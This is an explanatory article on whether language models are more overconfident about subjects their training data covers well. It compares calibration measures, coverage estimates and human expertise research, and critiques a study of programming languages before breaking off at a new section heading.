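# Are language models more overconfident about the subjects their training data covers best?

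## What would it mean for a model to be worse calibrated on familiar subjects?

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, including answers to questions. Readers who cannot check an answer have to rely on signs of the model's confidence, which help only if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Most models are overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. These averages don't show which subjects account for the overconfidence. It could be greatest on subjects with little training text, which is the natural guess, or on the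 subjects that the training data covers best.

That second idea comes from the psychology of expertise. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) noted that ranges people are 90% sure of contain the true value only about half the time, and that earlier studies disagreed on whether experts do any better. In one of those studies, graduate students of finance were more overconfident about stock prices than undergraduates. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, published in Psychological Science, links people's high opinion of their own knowledge in a field such as biology to claims of knowing concepts in that field that do not exist. If something similar holds for models, we would expect misplaced certainty on subjects like American film, on which they have a great deal of text. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) takes the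 contrary view for medicine, holding that miscalibration compounds on rare conditions with sparse training data. The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because "worse calibrated" has several meanings.

### Reading confidence from a model

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the options A, B, C and D and take the highest as the model's confidence. A free answer usually runs over several tokens. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, average over them:

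c = (1/T) × Σᵢ P(gᵢ | g₁, …, gᵢ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each term is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. The average of the terms differs from the probability of the whole answer, which is their product. Suppose a model gives 50% to the first token of a director's name and 100% to the second, because only one surname fits. The product is 50% and the average is 75%. Names that are easy to complete once begun therefore score higher on the average, and famous names are presumably easier to complete. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes another form of token-probability confidence, P(true), which avoids the problem of length. The model answers and is then asked whether its answer is true, and its confidence is the probability of "true" against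 "false".

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, called its stated confidence. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) first have the model give only its answer, then ask for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct. This works even with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. But the numbers can be crude. GPT-4o gave only round numbers on one of the tests that Michael and colleagues ran. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models answering scientific questions relied on a handful of high scores, which bore no relation to accuracy. Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong positive relation between stated confidence and accuracy on their questions. When a model does give the same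 few high scores regardless of the question, comparisons between subjects mostly reflect differences in accuracy. A model that always states 90% will look more overconfident on subjects it knows less about, because its accuracy falls while its stated confidence stays the same.

It is also uncertain how far a model's stated confidence reflects its knowledge of the subject. For each test question, Xia and colleagues retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. They estimated each document's influence on the stated number by comparing how training on the document and training on the number would change the model's parameters. In OLMo2-13B, an open model, the content documents had more influence in only 0.78 comparisons for every one in which the confidence documents did. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio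 was 1.42. Influence estimates are noisy, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, but the result for the larger model suggests that a stated 90% can depend more on how people write about confidence than on what the model has learned about the subject.

A third method is to repeat the question and measure how often the same answer comes back. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked models questions from it 100 times each and used the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence. Because the models picked tokens in proportion to their probabilities, this share effectively estimates the probability of the whole answer. By this measure OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated, but its stated confidence was well above its accuracy. Whether a model is overconfident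 can therefore depend on how its confidence is measured. Steyvers and Peters add that token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do.

Developers first pretrain a model on text, which produces a base model, and then usually fine-tune it by training it further on examples or rewards. Fine-tuning includes instruction tuning, which uses sample requests and replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers. Either can change a model's confidence without adding to its knowledge, so a comparison between subjects holds only for the version of the model tested.

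### What the measures capture

The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence on a set of questions minus accuracy on the same set. The eleven models that averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy had a gap of 9 points. A negative gap means underconfidence.

A gap of zero can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 50%, and gets 70% right in each half. Its mean confidence is 70%, its accuracy is 70% and its gap is nil, although none of its confidence levels means what it should. Expected calibration error (ECE) picks this up. A researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the distances, giving more weight to fuller bins:

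ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of answers and nₘ the number in bin m; accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. In the example, the ECE is 20 points. A milder, real case comes from LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues that asks for a person's age at death, given their sex and current age, and for the probability that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. OpenAI's o3 had a mean confidence of 54.1% and a mean score of 54.2%, yet its ECE was 2.9 points. Because the formula uses absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. A higher ECE in one subject than another therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is more overconfident in that subject.

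Neither measure looks at the wrong answers by themselves. Confidence on errors does: it is the mean confidence on the answers that turned out wrong. Ni and colleagues report an average of 0.765 over six models and three sets of questions, before any correction. The link with the gap is a matter of algebra. If a is accuracy, R the mean confidence on right answers and W the mean confidence on wrong ones, then mean confidence is aR + (1 − a)W, and subtracting a gives

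gap = (1 − a) × W − a × (1 − R)

The first term comes from the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and the second from how far its confidence in correct answers falls short of 100%. When a model is nearly always right about a subject, the error rate, 1 − a, is small, so even very high confidence in wrong answers adds little to the gap.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and Peters cite 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence and ignores the absolute level, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025)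 points out, so a model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), measures of this kind also depend heavily on how good the model is at the task, so a higher AUROC on familiar questions need not mean that the model has a better sense of its own limits there.

Models can also decline to answer, which may leave no confidence to measure. The benchmark AA-Omniscience accounts for this with a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and admissions of not knowing. A similar calculation from SimpleQA's results gives a rate of about 98% for GPT-4o (60.8% of questions wrong, 1.0% unattempted) and about 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (36.1% wrong, 35.0% unattempted). If a model declines more often in some subjects than in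 others, a gap measured only on attempted questions compares sets of questions that were selected differently.

### Two models and two subjects

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in a subject its training data covers well and 100 in one it covers thinly. It gets 90 right in the first subject, stating 90% confidence each time, and 40 right in the second, stating 40% each time, so it is perfectly calibrated in both. A second model has the same accuracy but states 95% confidence in the first subject and 70% in the second.

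| Model | Subject | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap | Confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Well covered | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| Calibrated | Sparse | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 40% |
| Second | Well covered | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 95% |
| Second | Sparse | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 70% |

The calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy in both subjects, yet its errors carry 90% confidence in the familiar subject and 40% in the sparse one. Anyone who is rightly 90% sure of each of a hundred claims will also be 90% sure of the ten that are false. Higher confidence on errors in familiar subjects is therefore not evidence of a fault. Good calibration produces it when accuracy is higher in those subjects, at least if the model's confidence doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones within a subject.

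The second model is miscalibrated, and which subject looks worse depends on the measure. Its gap is six times as large in the sparse subject, but its confidence on errors is higher in the familiar one. Taking every answer at its stated confidence would mislead someone far more about the sparse subject. Rechecking only the answers below 80% confidence would catch all 60 errors in the sparse subject and none of the ten in the familiar one. The result would be the same with the calibrated model. Discrimination doesn't differ between the subjects. Both models score 0.5 within each, because they give all their answers there equal confidence. Over all 200 questions, both score about 0.77 because both are more confident on the familiar subject.

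"Worse" can also mean that, among answers given with the same confidence, those about familiar subjects are right less often. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to fifty answers about famous films and fifty about obscure ones, and gets 35 of the first and 42 of the second right. At that confidence level, it is overconfident about famous films, with 70% right, and slightly underconfident about obscure ones, with 84% right. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy can still be smaller for famous films, since most answers about them may be at higher confidence levels where the model is reliable. Comparing answers at the same confidence is a more demanding test of the hypothesis than comparing overall gaps, because it tests whether familiarity raises confidence more than accuracy warrants. Comparing overall gaps has another weakness. Familiar questions are mostly easier, and the hard-easy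 effect, in which overconfidence is largest on hard questions and turns into underconfidence on easy ones, would by itself make the gap look worse on unfamiliar subjects.

### How researchers estimate coverage

To tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, all these comparisons need a measure of coverage, which is how much of the training data bears on a subject, language, fact or entity (a particular person, place or work). The companies behind most leading models keep their training data secret. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dreaming Up Authors* that developers filter the archive so heavily that the raw version is a poor guide to what a model was trained on. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of coverage.

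For entities, the stand-in for training coverage is some measure of popularity. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, use Wikipedia page views, scaled from 0 to 1. These scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.70 with signs of familiarity inside 22 models, which is good but means that the two measures still rank many entities differently. Page views also record what people read rather than the writing that models learn from. Ni and colleagues count the languages in which an entity has a Wikipedia page, which works best for comparing entities of the same kind. On the questions that ChatGPT answered correctly in their study, the median film director had pages in 28 languages and the median birthplace of a basketball player had pages in 132. These counts don't show that training data covers the typical birthplace nearly five times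 as well as the typical director.

Ni and colleagues also measure co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both entities in a fact, such as a film and its director. This comes closer to measuring exposure to the fact itself. For the basketball questions that ChatGPT answered correctly, the player and birthplace appeared together in a median of three documents, compared with one for the questions it got wrong. Counts this low are sensitive to a single extra page.

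Zhong and colleagues tried to estimate how much the web contains about academic papers by counting the search results for each paper's title and authors. This looks more direct than counting citations, but short titles match many unrelated pages. "Is this tragic or comic", by H. White, had no citations and returned 49.3 million results. Papers with more citations had more search results, as expected, only after the researchers discarded the top fifth of papers in each citation band. They preferred citation counts, which are stable and easy to obtain, though these measure attention from other researchers and only indirectly the amount of text.

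Comparisons of whole subjects use coarser stand-ins for coverage. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) estimates the coverage of programming languages from three rankings: use on the code-sharing site GitHub, a list by the engineering association IEEE, and the TIOBE index. Rankings don't show how far apart the languages are, and a language that companies use mainly in private code will rank higher than its share of public text warrants. For human languages, researchers often just separate high-resource languages such as English, which have abundant text online, from low-resource ones, which have little. These labels hide differences in how often individual facts appear. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated those frequencies in the data of OLMo, a family of models with public training text, and found that they strongly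 predicted which facts the model could recall, in one language after another.

### Counting in open training data

With OLMo, researchers can count occurrences in the training text directly instead of relying on stand-ins. Infini-gram, a search index over several open collections of training text, can count the occurrences of a string among trillions of tokens in milliseconds. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes these counts as a lower bound on exposure, because a sentence with a different quotation mark or line break counts as another string, and the index leaves out the separate mix of text on which the OLMo-2 models finish their pretraining. Counts of names can also be too high, because different people share a name, or too low, because a name has variants. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) deals with variants by adding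 together the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and so on. In its tally of 215 countries and territories in OLMo-2's data, a few names, such as the United States and France, are very frequent, and the great majority are far rarer.

Few studies have compared such counts with confidence. The closest to the hypothesis is *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which examines systems that look up documents when a model seems unsure of its answer. It groups questions by how often their entities occur in OLMo-2's training data of about four trillion tokens. Systems that relied on the model's own uncertainty did worse on questions with the most frequent entities, those occurring more than a thousand times, than on questions in the middle range. Min, Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is overconfidence, which kept the systems from looking anything up even when the model was wrong.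 However, they did not measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, and on the rarest entities the same systems did hardly better than a model with no documents. The results are consistent with a model that misjudges what it knows about both the rarest and the most frequent entities.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tests a narrower skill, whether a model's probabilities follow the numbers in a text. It also counts how often each number occurs in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. When the two numbers in a text differed more in frequency, base models tended to be worse calibrated and instruction-tuned models better calibrated. The models' own training data was secret, so Dolma served as a stand-in. Xia and colleagues did use the models' own data, but they examined which documents influence a stated number, not how many documents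 cover the subject. None of these three studies compares a model's overconfidence on each subject with the amount of text it saw on that subject.

Counts from an open collection may still be useful for models whose training data is closed. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's data to decide when Llama, Qwen and GPT models should look things up, and accuracy was up to 14 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. They attribute this to the overlap between large collections of web text. The result suggests, indirectly, that what is rare in one collection is mostly rare in the others.

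### Familiar subjects and unfamiliar facts

Most of these measures rate a subject or an entity, but a question asks for a particular fact, which can be much more obscure than its subject. Carrie Underwood is a famous singer, for example, but one SimpleQA question asks for the obscure date on which the American recording industry certified her album "Cry Pretty" as Gold. SimpleQA has many such questions because it includes only those that at least one of four OpenAI answers got wrong.

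Academic fields show the same pattern on a large scale. Zhong and colleagues asked three models who wrote various papers in eight disciplines. More than 98% of the names were wrong or missing for rarely cited papers, compared with less than 37% for highly cited ones, and errors fell as citations rose in every discipline. Of the 1.92 million papers in their collection, 37% had two citations or fewer. A field can have enormous coverage and still consist largely of items that rarely appear in the training data, so an average for "computer science" mixes questions about familiar and obscure items.

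How well the training data covers both entities in a fact does not determine whether a model will recognise it. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) gives the example of the footballer Diego Maradona and his much less famous brother Raul. Models readily recognise that Diego has a sibling named Raul, but have trouble with the equivalent statement that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Counts of how often the two names appear together are the same for both statements, so they cannot predict this difference. Min and colleagues describe a second limit of these counts. If two names never appear together, that is a strong sign that a claim linking them is false, but names that do appear together may be linked in some other way, for example as a film and its producer.

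The analogy with a human expert, whose general knowledge can make a guess feel like a memory, applies specifically to poorly covered facts in well-covered subjects. To test for this in a model, a researcher would hold the coverage of the fact constant and vary the coverage of the subject around it. This is difficult with real data because, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026), the prevalence of a specific fact is hard to estimate even with full access to the training data. The paper instead trains models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and controls how often each one occurs. But the invented entities have no obvious tie to the real world, so this method also removes the familiar subject. A closer test would train a model on invented facts about famous and obscure real entities, repeat each fact the same number of times, and compare the model's confidence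 in its wrong answers about the two groups.

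## Are human experts more overconfident in their own field?

Psychologists who study experts' confidence usually compare experts with novices on the same questions. The hypothesis about language models concerns one model's confidence on different subjects, so the equivalent human comparison is between one person's answers inside and outside their own field. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, an economist may be less overconfident than a novice about investment but still more overconfident about investment than about gardening.

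### Knowledge and difficulty

In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published "Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?" *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the experiments, in which people chose between two answers and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was right. In one task they judged whether a handwriting sample came from a European or an American. People who first studied ten samples labelled with the writer's origin got 71% right. Those who studied unlabelled samples got 51% right, about what guessing would give, and were much less well calibrated.

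Fifty doctoral students in psychology answered general-knowledge questions, and the researchers separated the best scorers from the worst and the easy questions from the hard ones. The worst scorers got 85% of the easy questions right, with a mean confidence of 82%. The best scorers got 69% of the hard ones right, with a mean confidence of 71%. But the best scorers were substantially underconfident on easy questions, and the worst scorers were substantially overconfident on hard ones. Across 16 experiments of this kind, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions, but by too little. This is called the hard-easy effect, and some of it may be a statistical artefact.

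Expertise therefore reduces overconfidence by making questions easier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested whether experts, having thought about their whole field, might be better at recognising where their knowledge ends. The researchers gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set, so the two sets were equally hard for them. Their calibration was also the same on both, so they were no more or less overconfident about psychology than about general knowledge.

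This is the closest human counterpart to comparing a model's subjects, and it counts against the hypothesis. However, it covers only one field and people still in training, and small differences are hard to detect. In simulations, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that a person who says 80% when they should say 70%, and 20% when they should say 35%, can have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test. Pooling many people's answers, as the researchers did, reduces this problem.

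Experts can also meet very hard questions in their own field, and their confidence may fall only a little when a question is beyond what they know. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, cites a study in which physicians' confidence in their diagnoses stayed at 70% on difficult cases, although they diagnosed only 5.8% of them correctly. The study had no comparison group of laypeople, so it can't show that medical training caused the overconfidence.

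### Why experts' ranges miss as often as novices'

McKenzie and colleagues asked 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, to answer questions with ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value, instead of single answers. Twenty questions were about the IT industry and twenty were about the university. Each group was therefore expert on one half and novice on the other, so the researchers could separate the effect of expertise from differences between the groups, such as age, and between the two sets of questions.

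The share of ranges that contain the true value is called the hit rate. For a range with midpoint m and width g, and a true value t, there is a hit when

|t − m| ≤ g / 2

The left side is the error of the midpoint. In 2001, 24% of the university's students came from San Diego. Suppose a student answers "18% to 28%" and an IT professional "15% to 55%". The student's midpoint is off by 1 percentage point and the professional's by 11, but the professional's range still contains the truth because it is four times as wide as the student's. A more accurate midpoint raises the hit rate and a narrower range lowers it, so if experts' errors and widths are both half those of novices, the two groups hit equally often.

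| Type of question | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Experts' midpoints | Experts' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Closer to the truth | Narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Closer to the truth | No reliable difference |

On the percentage questions, the experts knew more but used that knowledge to give narrower ranges, so they were about as overconfident as the novices. On the quantities, the experts did somewhat better. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because the true values for the IT industry averaged more than 27 billion, and students found it hard to make their ranges wide enough for such large numbers. The researchers expect experts and novices to usually have similar hit rates.

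On the percentage questions, both the IT professionals and the students had a higher hit rate for the university than for the IT industry, probably because the university questions were easier to answer with a range. Without a second group to compare, a researcher who tests a single language model on two subjects could mistake such a difference between the questions for an effect of expertise. Testing several models with different training data would help, provided that they are strongest in different subjects.

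Other studies of ranges mostly agree. McKenzie and colleagues cite one in which currency experts made better point forecasts of exchange rates than well-informed novices, but both groups' 90% ranges had hit rates of 40% to 56%. Professional auditors did much better, with a hit rate of 93% for ranges they were 98% sure of, but the experimenters had given them detailed training in probability. The finance study in which graduate students were more overconfident than undergraduates is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because the students gave probabilities for six fixed ranges of price change, and the two groups' predictions were very similar.

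People do not expect experts to miss so often. When McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to 136 other students, the students predicted a hit rate of 75% for experts and 48% for novices. These predictions were 31 points too high for experts and 7 points too high for novices. A likely reason is that people can see at once how precise a range is, but need many ranges and their true values to judge someone's calibration.

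Neither the students nor the IT professionals made such estimates regularly. Weather forecasters, by contrast, attach probabilities to their forecasts every day, usually for years, and soon learn whether it rained. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that forecasters are quite well calibrated and think this practice may explain it, though they add that the evidence on training is thin. Training a model on a large amount of text about a subject is more like teaching it the subject than giving it practice at judging its own answers, which is a different kind of expertise.

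### Experts' confidence in their errors

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The experts were less overconfident overall, and more confident when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts.

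According to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, the experts' lower overconfidence could be explained by the fact that they got more answers right. The same questions were easier for them. An invented example shows how the averages can improve while confidence on errors gets worse:

| Person | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
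|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexpert | 60% | 80% | 70% | 76% | 16 points |
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 75% | 87% | 7 points |

The expert's gap is less than half the nonexpert's, although the expert is surer of each mistake. If the expert faced harder questions, got only 60% right and stayed as confident as before in both right and wrong answers, the gap would be 24 points, larger than the nonexpert's. The comparison therefore depends on whether experts' confidence stays that high on harder questions. The psychology students were equally well calibrated in and out of their field when their accuracy was equal, which suggests that confidence falls enough to keep the expert's gap from becoming the larger one. The physicians' 70% suggests that confidence sometimes hardly falls at all.

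Han and Dunning also measured discrimination. They used resolution, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy developed for forecasts:

resolution = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accₘ − acc)²

The symbols are the same as in expected calibration error, and acc is the accuracy over all answers. Suppose someone gives half their answers at 90% confidence and half at 60%. If 90% of the first half and 60% of the second are right, overall accuracy is 75% and resolution is 0.0225. If 75% of each half is right, resolution is zero, because the more confident answers were right no more often than the others.

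Experts' resolution was low, much like that of nonexperts. The measure itself may partly explain this, because resolution cannot exceed acc × (1 − acc), which is 0.24 for a person who gets 60% right but only 0.09 for one who gets 90% right. Experts who make few errors therefore have a lower maximum score, so they may be better than nonexperts at telling which of their answers are doubtful even when their scores are similar. This limit doesn't affect the finding about confidence on errors, but that finding is subject to a selection effect. The questions that even experts get wrong may be more likely to have a tempting wrong answer.

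### Explaining and recognising

The strongest evidence that expertise can make people more overconfident comes from tasks other than choosing an answer. People tend to think they understand how a zipper or an earthquake works until they have to explain it, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) tested whether knowing a field protects people from this error. Participants judged how well they could explain various topics, then wrote full explanations and were surprised by how limited their understanding was.

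Education helped people judge how well they understood topics they were merely familiar with, and the better educated judged this accurately. But even they overestimated their understanding of topics related to their college major. A third experiment traced this to people not recognising how much detail they had forgotten since studying the subject. This difference between a person's own field and other familiar topics is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. It may not extend to short factual questions, which most tests of language models use. People don't seem to overestimate their knowledge of the world's capital cities, for instance, perhaps because they can tell at once whether a name comes to mind.

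Another kind of error is overclaiming, in which people say they know things that do not exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found that people who rated their knowledge of finance more highly were more likely to claim to know invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

That is only a correlation, but *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015) describes another experiment that altered how expert people felt. Some participants took an easy geography quiz and others took a difficult one. Doing well on the easy quiz raised participants' opinion of their geographical knowledge and made them more likely than the others to say afterwards that they were familiar with places that don't exist.

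Overclaiming, or claiming to know things that don't exist, does not support the hypothesis, because it rises with how expert people feel but falls with real expertise. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their studies and found that the more people knew about a topic, the less likely they were to claim knowledge of its nonexistent terms. They found the same when they compared experts with novices in medicine and in developmental psychology, and when they manipulated expertise in an experiment. The effect was modest, and strongest among people who saw themselves as experts.

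The two papers are compatible. Among equally knowledgeable people, those who feel more expert overclaim more, but among people who feel equally expert, those who know more overclaim less. Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew a term. Less knowledgeable people were more likely to deliberate, which may have given them a false sense of familiarity.

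Extra information can make people feel more expert without making them more accurate. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp had people read a case study in stages and answer questions about it. Their confidence rose with each stage, but their accuracy did not increase significantly. By the end of the fourth stage, more than 90% of them were overconfident. For a language model, the equivalent would be training text that makes a subject more familiar without supplying the facts needed to answer the questions.

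### Three kinds of overconfidence

Some of the disagreement about experts arises because people use "overconfidence" for several different errors. *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review of research in several disciplines, distinguishes them. Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow, as the students and IT professionals did. Overestimation, which the overconfidence gap measures, means judging one's answers to be correct more often than they are. Overplacement means overrating one's performance relative to one's peers.

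The review found that experts are overprecise however researchers define expertise, but so is nearly everyone else. People defined as experts by their experience or job title typically overestimated themselves, while results were mixed for people who had shown their knowledge on a test. The few studies of overplacement mostly defined experts by their knowledge and found that they tended to rank themselves too low.

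Training coverage is more like a person's experience than their test score, because it measures how much text a model has seen on a subject, not how much it can recall. The review therefore gives some support to the hypothesis that models are more overconfident about well-covered subjects. But a finding that experienced people overestimate themselves doesn't show that they do so more than novices, or more than they would outside their field. The usual tests of models also don't measure overplacement, which is overrating one's performance relative to others. They measure how likely a model thinks its answer is to be right.

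### Predictions for language models

If models resemble people, the overconfidence gap should be smaller in well-covered subjects, as long as the models are more accurate there. On equally difficult questions, the gap should be about the same in every subject. Expected calibration error is harder to predict because underconfidence also increases it. The best scorers in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment were substantially underconfident on easy questions, so a model could have a large calibration error in a subject it knows very well.

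Confidence in wrong answers should be at least as high in familiar subjects as in unfamiliar ones, and probably higher. Han and Dunning's results suggest this, although they compared different people on the same questions, not the same people on different subjects. Discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, should improve little, if at all. Readers would then find fewer mistakes in a well-covered subject than in a sparse one, but the model's confidence would be no more help in finding them.

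The human evidence is least favourable to the claim that answers about familiar subjects are right less often than equally confident answers about unfamiliar ones. The psychology students' answers showed no such difference when the questions were equally difficult. When familiar questions are easier, the hard-easy effect predicts the opposite, because answers to easy questions are right more often than equally confident answers to hard ones.

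Testing models on explanations or invented terms might give a different result. Going by Fisher and Keil's experiments, a model should overrate its explanations most in the subjects it was trained on most, at least if it has lost detail the way people do. It should accept fewer invented terms as real in subjects where it recognises more of the real terms. Among subjects where it recognises equally many real terms, it should accept more invented ones where it rates its own knowledge more highly.

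## Does the gap between confidence and accuracy grow or shrink in well-covered subjects?

In most comparisons of whole subjects, models are less overconfident where they know more. This agrees with the human evidence and counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. But few of these comparisons report both accuracy and confidence, and fewer still estimate how much training text each subject has. Programming languages are useful here because usage rankings give a rough idea of how well each is covered.

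### Programming languages

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people with little competence at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it. Researchers use the name both when weaker performers overrate themselves more than stronger ones do and when one person overrates themselves more in their weaker fields. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tests for both patterns in six models, including GPT-4o, o1, Phi-4 and Mistral 7B. Only the comparison within a single model tests whether a model is more overconfident about the subjects its training data covers best.

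The models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, based on a public dataset called CodeNet. The questions covered syntax and how to write, understand and repair code. One question was which types of variable in Perl start with a dollar sign. Most languages had 1,000 questions, but Ada had 118 and Ceylon had 90.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For stated confidence, the model gave a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. For pairwise confidence, it read two questions and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers turned these choices into scores with Elo, the chess rating system, by treating each question as a player that wins when the model chooses it. They also used TrueSkill, a similar system. They then calculated the overconfidence gap for each language.

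The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger in programming languages where the models did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, the models were better calibrated or even underconfident. The study found this pattern for both kinds of confidence, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models were more overconfident about the subjects their training data covers best.

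The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The study shows the gaps for individual languages only in plots, and its numerical tests measure something else. In its tables, "overestimation" is stated confidence minus pairwise confidence, so accuracy drops out of the subtraction. An invented example shows what can happen:

| Language | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Pairwise confidence | Gap, stated | Gap, pairwise | Stated minus pairwise |
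|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 50% | 80% | 60% | 30 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Python | 90% | 92% | 65% | 2 points | −25 points | 27 points |

This model is less overconfident about Python by either measure of confidence, but the difference between the two measures is larger there. Across the 37 languages, the study found a rank correlation of 0.775 between that difference and accuracy. The correlation is compatible with less overconfidence in Python but doesn't demonstrate it. The study's discussion of the result contradicts its abstract by saying that overestimation is higher where models perform better, and concludes that stated confidence becomes unreliable in those languages.

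Pairwise scores are also not probabilities. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that the lowest-rated question scores 0 and the highest-rated scores 1:

scoreᵢ = (Sᵢ − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

The study rescales each model's confidence ratings so that its lowest becomes 0. A model that is about 99% sure of every answer could therefore easily have an average score of about 0.5. If it gets 90% of the Python questions right, it appears underconfident by 40 points. When the study compares models, it finds signs of underconfidence in the stronger ones that stated confidence alone does not show. The rescaling could produce these signs by itself.

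Some of the correlations are probably copying errors. The study reports the same three coefficients and p-values for its comparison of 37 languages and its comparison of six models, and it repeats the coefficients as the baseline for a test on eight languages. The rank correlation is 0.775, with a p-value of about two in a hundred million, which is correct for 37 languages. For six models, the p-value would be about 0.07. Six models without ties also can't produce a rank correlation of 0.775, since the nearest possible values are 0.771 and 0.829.

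The tests against usage rankings bear most directly on coverage. The rank correlations were 0.797 for GitHub's ranking, 0.741 for the TIOBE index and 0.683 for the IEEE's list, and the study takes these as evidence of greater overconfidence in rarer languages. But it correlated the rankings with confidence itself, without subtracting accuracy. Taken literally, the results would mean that models are more confident about rare languages than common ones, which would be much stranger. The p-values are also far too large for 37 languages. The study reports 0.0013 for GitHub's ranking, but a correlation that strong across all 37 would have a p-value of a few billionths. The rankings probably covered only some of the languages, and such lists tend to leave out the rarest.

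Chance could also contribute to the pattern. If a model's true accuracy on Ceylon is 60%, its score on 90 questions will be off by more than 5 points about a third of the time. A score that is too low by chance makes the model look both less competent and more overconfident, because the researchers measure overconfidence by subtracting that same score from the model's confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the Dunning-Kruger effect may be purely statistical, in people as well as in models.

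Even so, the direction the study describes is plausible. It cites earlier work on code that found confidence often stays high on unfamiliar tasks while accuracy falls, so the gap widens.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

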